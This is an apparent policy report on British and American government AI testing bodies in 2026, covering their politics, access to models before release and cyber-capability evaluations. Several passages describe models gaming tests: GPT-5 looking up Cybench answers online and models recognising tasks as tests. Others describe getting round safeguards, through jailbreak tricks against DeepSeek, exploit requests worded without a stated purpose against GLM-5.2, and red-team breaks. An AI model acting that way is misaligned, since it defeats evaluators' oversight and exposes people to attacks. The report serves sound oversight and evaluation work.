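Few people in Washington argue that $10 million is enough for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that sum in an amendment, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure.

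Staff matter as well as money, and Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Yet in the documents published with their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention, so these credits are weak evidence about the quality of its work, though they do show whose findings the public could see.

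### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, and some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with the company. Having worked for a developer cannot have been the whole objection, since Christiano had come from OpenAI and kept his job.

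Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over, then resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, Burns was the last permanent director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since Fall left.

CAISI's work also became less public in the same months. In May, the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not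 resumed publishing.

The order also reduced CAISI's standing. It gave the classified tests to other agencies (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and some officials complained that a new group would be doing the work CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models. It apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to that model in June, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

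A testing body with no legal powers can affect what happens by persuading officials or publishing its findings. By the summer, CAISI could not publish, and the officials making the decisions were mostly listening to other people.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. That month, five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration about the wider problem of its unpredictable limits on access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

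The most recent change is also the hardest to confirm. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement gives Congress no written order to review and makes it unclear which official is responsible for the result.

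### How close testers should be to security officials

Testers benefit from working with security agencies. If a model writes working code to break into a common type of server, a civilian laboratory can confirm that the code works, but an intelligence agency may know whether hostile groups already have something better, and so whether the model would make them more capable. AISI can ask such questions. It works with the NCSC and with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which helps it judge what models know about dangerous science.

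Those links also give AISI influence. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so her team's warnings could reach the Prime Minister through her. Transformer contrasts this with CAISI, whose experts no one in the federal government is required to consult.

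Some people hope that closeness to the White House will bring CAISI more prominence and money in the same way. The British case gives this hope only limited support. AISI's predecessor already had £100 million in 2023, before the turn towards security, largely because a prime minister took a personal interest. An institute can also lose influence that depends on individuals when they leave. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026, though she stayed as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

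Critics of the American arrangement fear that officials will tone down findings to suit the President or the industry. Nobody has reported a case of this, but outsiders couldn't detect one while CAISI publishes nothing. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, raised a broader objection, telling the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and push consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

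A security agency may also decide what counts as a danger by what it already watches for. AISI's decision to leave bias to others shows how a security remit narrows the work, even when a government has sensible reasons for it.

Close ties to intelligence agencies do not necessarily make a testing body secretive. AISI has kept publishing while led by a former GCHQ official. It released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried the company, six days after Anthropic announced it. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the British public sees only part of it. This secrecy is defensible for working instructions for causing harm or flaws that have not been fixed, but much less so for whether a model passed or failed.

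The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where American government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. An attacker could learn more from a detailed AI evaluation than from a crash test, so some details may have to stay secret. But a government could commit to publishing a summary of each result by a fixed date, and require a named official to give written reasons for withholding one. CAISI had no such protection when the instruction came in June.

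### Inside a ministry or independent

AISI has no such protection either. Kyle told Parliament that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing open as well as closed models. A minister who can widen the institute's work by letter could presumably also narrow it, or tell it to stop publishing.

In January 2025 the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). An Act of Parliament would then establish the institute and define its role, and ministers would have to go back to Parliament to change either. Parliament has not passed such an Act. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends going further by making AISI an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers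 do not direct day to day.

An independent testing body would have to write to the minister, whereas a director inside the ministry can easily speak to the minister in person. AISI's directors, who are inside the ministry, also write letters. On 30 November 2026 they published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The same day Burnham warned MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point". AISI was more guarded, saying it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but thought that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. AISI plainly has the government's attention, but it is hard to say how much of it AISI would keep if it moved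 outside the ministry.

In the United States, Obernolte's bill would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, making the centre harder to abolish. But to save Burns's job and keep the centre publishing reports, a law would also have had to restrict the grounds for dismissing a director and require publication. The campaign group ControlAI wants to move the centre out of the Commerce Department and turn it into a regulator.

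### Whether a tester can also be a regulator

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and it does not learn how they trained the models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement in August 2026. He said that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies and that only the United States could match this, according to Reuters' *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. He said he would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public.

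People who want AISI to remain an adviser worry that companies would tell a regulator less. At present a developer's engineers can show AISI a half-finished model, admit that a filter is weak and ask for help. OpenAI has worked this way with AISI's red team, which broke safeguards that the company then tried to repair. If the same testers could block a release, the company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation, and AISI might get only what the law required. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator, and ministers have shown little interest in doing so. Asked about new powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, and Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, both answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

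ControlAI instead proposes building an independent British regulator on AISI. The argument is that testing should not depend on goodwill, which a company can withdraw when the tests matter most. A critic quoted by PoliticsHome warned against "waiting for companies to stop cooperating" before giving the government powers, since legislation would take a year or more. Companies had been slow to give AISI the access they agreed to at Bletchley. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also pointed to AISI's lack of statutory power and called for an independent oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

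The two sides are partly talking about different things. A legal power can secure access to a model, but it cannot make a company's staff speak frankly with testers about where to look, which may save weeks when the model is new. Frank conversation does little good, though, if the company ignores the test results and releases the model anyway. AISI could currently respond only by publishing its findings or persuading a minister to complain.

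In November 2026, a Commons committee proposed that AISI supply evidence and a separate regulator enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Aviation works somewhat like this, with one body investigating accidents and another licensing airlines. People speak candidly to accident investigators partly because the law limits how others can use what they say. AISI would need a similar rule. Developers would treat AISI and the regulator as one body if AISI passed on everything it heard, but if it shared nothing, the regulator would have to recruit its own testers from the same small pool.

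## Getting access to models before release

Government testers can do little until a developer lets them use a model, and the developer usually decides which version they see and for how long. Britain has relied on voluntary access since 2023. For about 15 months, the United States required developers to report on their work, but it then went back to voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 it has run a voluntary scheme under secret rules.

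### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Suppose testers want to know whether a new model can break into a common type of mail server. If they can only use the finished product as a customer would, and the model refuses to help, they learn that its safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have broken in. They need to know both, because a week after release, somebody may find a wording that the model doesn't refuse.

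By trying the same attack with and without safeguards, testers can tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it. Developers often have a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse requests, and they can also switch off its filters. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving government testers models with safeguards removed, along with unreleased versions of their filters. Some testers can also read the model's full reasoning, which customers usually see only in summary. It may show that the model stopped early or identified the task as a possible test.

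Technical documents help testers decide where to look. If the developer's staff found the model unusually good at analysing one kind of software, the government's testers can start there instead of spending a week finding that out. The documents can also let testers check whether the test questions were in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless. Developers have shared less of this material, and AISI does not learn how they trained their models.

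With a copy of the weights, testers can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, as a thief would, and examine its internal calculations. They can also keep classified questions from the developer, whose staff could in principle read every test if the company hosted the model. But an extra copy adds to the risk of theft, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. No developer of closed models is publicly known to have given AISI or CAISI its weights for testing. Government custody is possible, though. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for scientists to use in their research.

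Developers of open models publish the weights on release day. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing the company's permission, but by then anyone could download them.

Testers also need time. An agent may spend hours on a hacking task, and testers have to repeat the task to rule out a fluke. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, which gave outside experts months to examine it. The non-profit tester METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. Developers often keep adjusting a model until launch, so testers may report on a version that is never released.

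### Britain's voluntary access since 2023

AISI's access began with a promise that four developers made at Bletchley in November 2023, which did not specify a version, a deadline or a minimum period. In early 2024 companies were pressing AISI to explain which tests it would run and how long they would take. By late April, three of the four had reportedly still not kept their promise. The next month AISI published results for five models without naming them, so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly.

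Access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it that June, and by the end of the year AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In August 2026 the AI minister claimed that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which would be much better access than it had in April 2024.

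Developers don't always give AISI access to a model before release. Google later confirmed that it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter of complaint, but Google faced no penalty. AISI doesn't publish a complete list of the models it receives or when it receives them, so outsiders have to piece this together from its reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Many system cards leave out at least one important detail about outside testing: who the testers were, which version they used, or whether they had it without safeguards.

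### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 legally required companies to provide information, but not access to their models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government survey companies about the country's industrial capacity and require them to answer. A person who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives.

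Companies had to report any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its own red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster. The first reports were due in late January 2024.

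In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run above the threshold under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

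Unlike every voluntary arrangement so far, the duty let the government find out about a model while the company was still planning it. But officials could not use the model, and they depended on tests that the company had designed and run. It is also hard to say how much they learned, because the Act generally keeps companies' answers confidential, and outside estimates date the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations to early 2025, just after the duty ended.

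### American agreements with developers

In August 2024, while the reporting duty was still in force, the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. Unlike the reporting duty, these agreements let government staff work with the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results or include every frontier developer. Outsiders also cannot tell from the phrase "major new models" who decides whether a model is major, which matters when companies release several versions a year.

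The agreements continued under the new president and after the institute was renamed. CAISI signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All three companies had released models in the 21 months since the first agreements. The Commerce Department later removed its announcement, but this does not show that the agreements lapsed.

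### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

By the time of those agreements, the White House was planning a larger scheme in which CAISI would have a smaller role. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the signing of an executive order on 21 May 2026 because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. He signed a revised version twelve days later. An early draft would have made the vetting mandatory. The draft he abandoned would have given the government 90 days with a model, while the final order gives it 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials who worried about security and those who opposed regulation.

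The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development passes the classified threshold for a covered frontier model. Officials presumably have to use the model to answer. The order, as published in the Federal Register, sets no time limit for this step, so the step could add to the 30 days.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as banks or power companies, that use a model early to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The period is counted back from the partners' access, which may come weeks before the public's, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the wording would allow a developer to give the agencies only a weekend.

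In return, the agencies must accept requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The requirements on use matter because the NSA has its own interest in models that are good at hacking. The order leaves the details to the framework that the agencies were to design with developers. It also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer whose model the agencies misused would need another legal ground, such as a separate contract.

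Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together. Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. In the spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 70 more organisations use its Mythos model, but the objection did not last long. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced an expansion from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

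The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it governs only how officials may read this section of the order and leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public.

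The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the order and the export controls a stark contradiction. The complaint is fair politically, but the two are compatible as written. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to set up compulsory licensing, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. If so, the order's ban on licensing gave developers little new protection.

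### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August 2026, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to companies in the scheme. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

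Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This could put those developers at a commercial disadvantage, since larger rivals can plan a launch around rules that open-source developers cannot read. It is also a security problem, because testing before release matters most for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or limit it to trusted partners if a test goes badly, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

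The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

The White House had still not released the text by early November. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

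Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 matching records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. But the government had to provide a list describing the withheld records, and that list is the best public evidence of how the scheme works.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had settled the rules. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National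 Cyber Director's office. This suggests that companies proposed partners and officials approved them, but the messages might show something different.

The remaining record is a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the abandoned signing. The government cited it as the document covering the framework's legal authority but withheld it, partly as legal advice. Companies and members of Congress therefore cannot read the administration's explanation of its legal authority to run the framework.

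The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is plausible for the partners' names, since knowing which power companies are looking for flaws could help an attacker. It is much less plausible for rules on how long agencies may keep a model or whether a developer can challenge a decision. Trump's order classified the hacking tests but did not require the framework to be secret.

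The secrecy also affects Britain. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it may have to wait until the American review ends, and could lose some of the early access it spent two years obtaining.

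### What voluntary and compelled access have produced

Voluntary access has so far produced more than compulsion. It gave government testers working copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Mythos before the public had them, and AISI published some of what it found. The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 produced documents the public has never seen. This is weak evidence against compulsion, however, because the order never required access to a model and lasted less than 15 months. Neither Britain nor the United States has tried legally requiring developers to hand over models for testing.

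Voluntary access has also left large gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that reviews under the 2026 order could leave more if they are too short to identify the risks. Chinese developers have no evident reason to take part.

Supporters of voluntary testing think it needs only modest changes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to a proposal that would require no new law, in which developers would agree to show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Such an agreement would be quick to make and could help with willing companies, but it would not affect the others.

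The 2026 order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, but many people in Washington doubt that taking part is really voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it had done so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

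The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that OpenAI did not feel free to launch over the government's objection, but weaker evidence that a company would suffer for refusing to be tested. Anthropic had been giving the government early access to its models since 2024, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic anyway. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the order, so nobody outside the government knows what would happen if one did.

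A company watching these events could cooperate more to keep officials friendly, or it could show testers as little as possible because their findings may delay a launch. Outsiders would find the second response hard to detect, because the company could truthfully say it had taken part in testing even if it gave testers only three days with the finished product and no access to a version without safeguards.

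The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap. None of the signatories' deadlines that CNA reported in December concerns access for government testers. The administration could, without waiting for Congress, state after each launch which agencies had early access to the model, for how many days, and with which safeguards switched off. This information seems unlikely to help an attacker.

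## Testing models for cyberattack capability

Hacking is easier to test than most other dangerous skills, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers hide a short string of text, called a flag, in a part of a system that an outsider should not be able to read. A model that returns the right string has almost certainly got in. Security professionals practise with the same exercise, called capture the flag. The British and American testing bodies both use it, and AISI also builds simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The tests behind the classified American threshold may be similar, but nobody outside the government can check whether they are.

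### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI has 96 short tasks, each in a small self-contained system. A model might have to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, or find a weakness in a website. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. The lowest level suits someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses 70 of the tasks, only eight of them at expert level.

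A model on its own produces only text, so testers connect it to a program called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands and returns the results. They also cap the number of tokens it may use. Both the scaffold and the cap affect the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold. The model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it could match an earlier score with about 13 per cent of the tokens. A low score may therefore mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full capability.

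Short tasks also leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network, move from one machine to the next and keep track of what worked, often over several days. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted along a route. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines in four separate parts of a network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and faces a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Testers can count the steps a model completes even when it doesn't finish the attack.

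### AISI's results from December 2025 to May 2026

The December 2025 report covered two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half, and during 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve any expert-level task. Models did much worse on a cyber range with nine flags. AISI published results for the first three flags. Although models could attempt each of these separately, they rarely captured the second or third.

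Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026, and in AISI's tests it finished the range in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level short tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

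In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Anthropic used the same name for both versions of Mythos Preview. A government that tests only an early version may therefore underestimate the model that customers eventually get.

AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. For each short task, it records or estimates how long a human expert would take. It then calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds a given proportion of the time. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

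In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and described that figure as an upper bound. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. However, the chart in the December report goes back to early 2023, whereas the February estimate starts in late 2024, so some of the change may come from leaving out slower years rather than from faster progress that winter.

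The February estimate is reasonably stable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period. The estimated task lengths are less reliable. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those.

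Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months, but Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5 was not the most capable model at hacking when it was released, so the comparison exaggerates the speed of progress, though probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests could not settle this because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and they cannot measure the limit of a model that solves every task.

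### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Even one success would have shown that the model can complete the attack, provided the testers had checked that it did not cheat. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the exact interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true rate just under 7 per cent would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 65 per cent would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent.

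There were too few attempts to conclude that the newer Mythos Preview is twice as good as GPT-5.5 at this attack. If the two models were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, one would still lead by three or more about 37 per cent of the time by chance. The newer Mythos Preview's lead over its earlier version on this range is equally uncertain.

Three successes against none could be luck, since equally capable models would produce a gap that large about 21 per cent of the time. The better evidence that Mythos Preview surpassed Opus 4.6 is that it got six steps further on average and did well on the short tasks. For the same reason, a run of failures is weak evidence of safety. A model that fails all ten attempts may still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent. The limit is 52 per cent after five failures in five attempts, and AISI gave some older models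 only five full-length attempts.

More attempts would help. If one model's true success rate were 30 per cent and another's 60 per cent, about 40 attempts with each would reveal the difference four times out of five. AISI put the price of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 40 would cost about $3,400. That is a small sum for a national testing body, even if a newer model costs several times as much. Getting enough time with an unreleased model may be harder than paying for the attempts.

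Testers can't learn how a model would do on one range by running it on another, however many times they run it. A thousand runs of The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that range, but a different network might contain an obstacle that stops the model every time. AISI has few ranges, which is partly why it treats them as weaker evidence than its short tasks when it compares models.

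### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about models from Chinese developers, which President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate, than about any others. Many of these models are open, so their lag behind the best American models is also the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can use similar capabilities without safeguards.

In the first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a label that the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted.

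A customer choosing a model may see a low hacking score as a defect, but for a government worried about attacks, a model that hacks badly is less dangerous. Lutnick's summary confused these two uses of the score, treating DeepSeek's lower scores both as a weakness and as a reason to consider the models dangerous. Better evidence of danger in the evaluation was that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

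The claim of dominance also depends on which American model is compared. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside those of earlier models. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 per cent. But Anthropic's Opus 4 solved only 46.9 per cent, and OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss, solved 49.5 per cent. GPT-5's lead over these two American models was larger than their lead over DeepSeek. CAISI also found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a Cybench answer online, though these probably account for little of its lead.

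CAISI's later reports were more carefully written and explained more of its method. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested about two months. CAISI (2026) selected its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against choosing tests that favor one side.

To combine different tests into one measure, CAISI borrowed a technique from the analysis of school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

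p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into points so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

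The eight-month figure covers five subjects, including mathematics, and cyber counts for only a fifth of it. On the cyber benchmark, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32 per cent from a sample of the tasks, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. AISI looked at hacking alone and found a shorter lag. On its short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as a model released five months earlier.

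The two bodies agreed more closely on GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Both found it similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI found it about as good as a model nearly seven months older. A model may do well on separate skills and still fail to carry out a long attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the later jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

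CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows the limits of a safeguard that reacts to how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit real flaws and stated no such purpose.

The same assessment reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of the 285 challenges and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent, with standard errors of just under three points. The 95 per cent intervals are about 65 to 76 per cent and 60 to 71 per cent, which overlap despite being far narrower than ten attempts at a range can provide. The order reversed on a second benchmark, which tests how far a model can exploit a known flaw, with Mythos Preview scoring 57 per cent and GPT-5.5 scoring 41 per cent.

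In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its release. It completed an average of 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model had finished it in seven of ten. Equally capable models would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

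Kimi K3's single success may matter more than its average. Three months earlier, no model had completed this attack. Kimi K3 now could, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

CAISI published its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing model assessments. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models at first or CAISI obtained exceptions. If CAISI continues to publish assessments only of foreign models, the public will learn about the weaknesses of American models mainly from Britain.

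### A network without a planted route

The Last Ones lacks the alarms that real companies have and the people who respond to them, so a model can attack conspicuously without being thrown out. AISI also planted the weaknesses, which guaranteed at least one route to the end. AISI's April result therefore showed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

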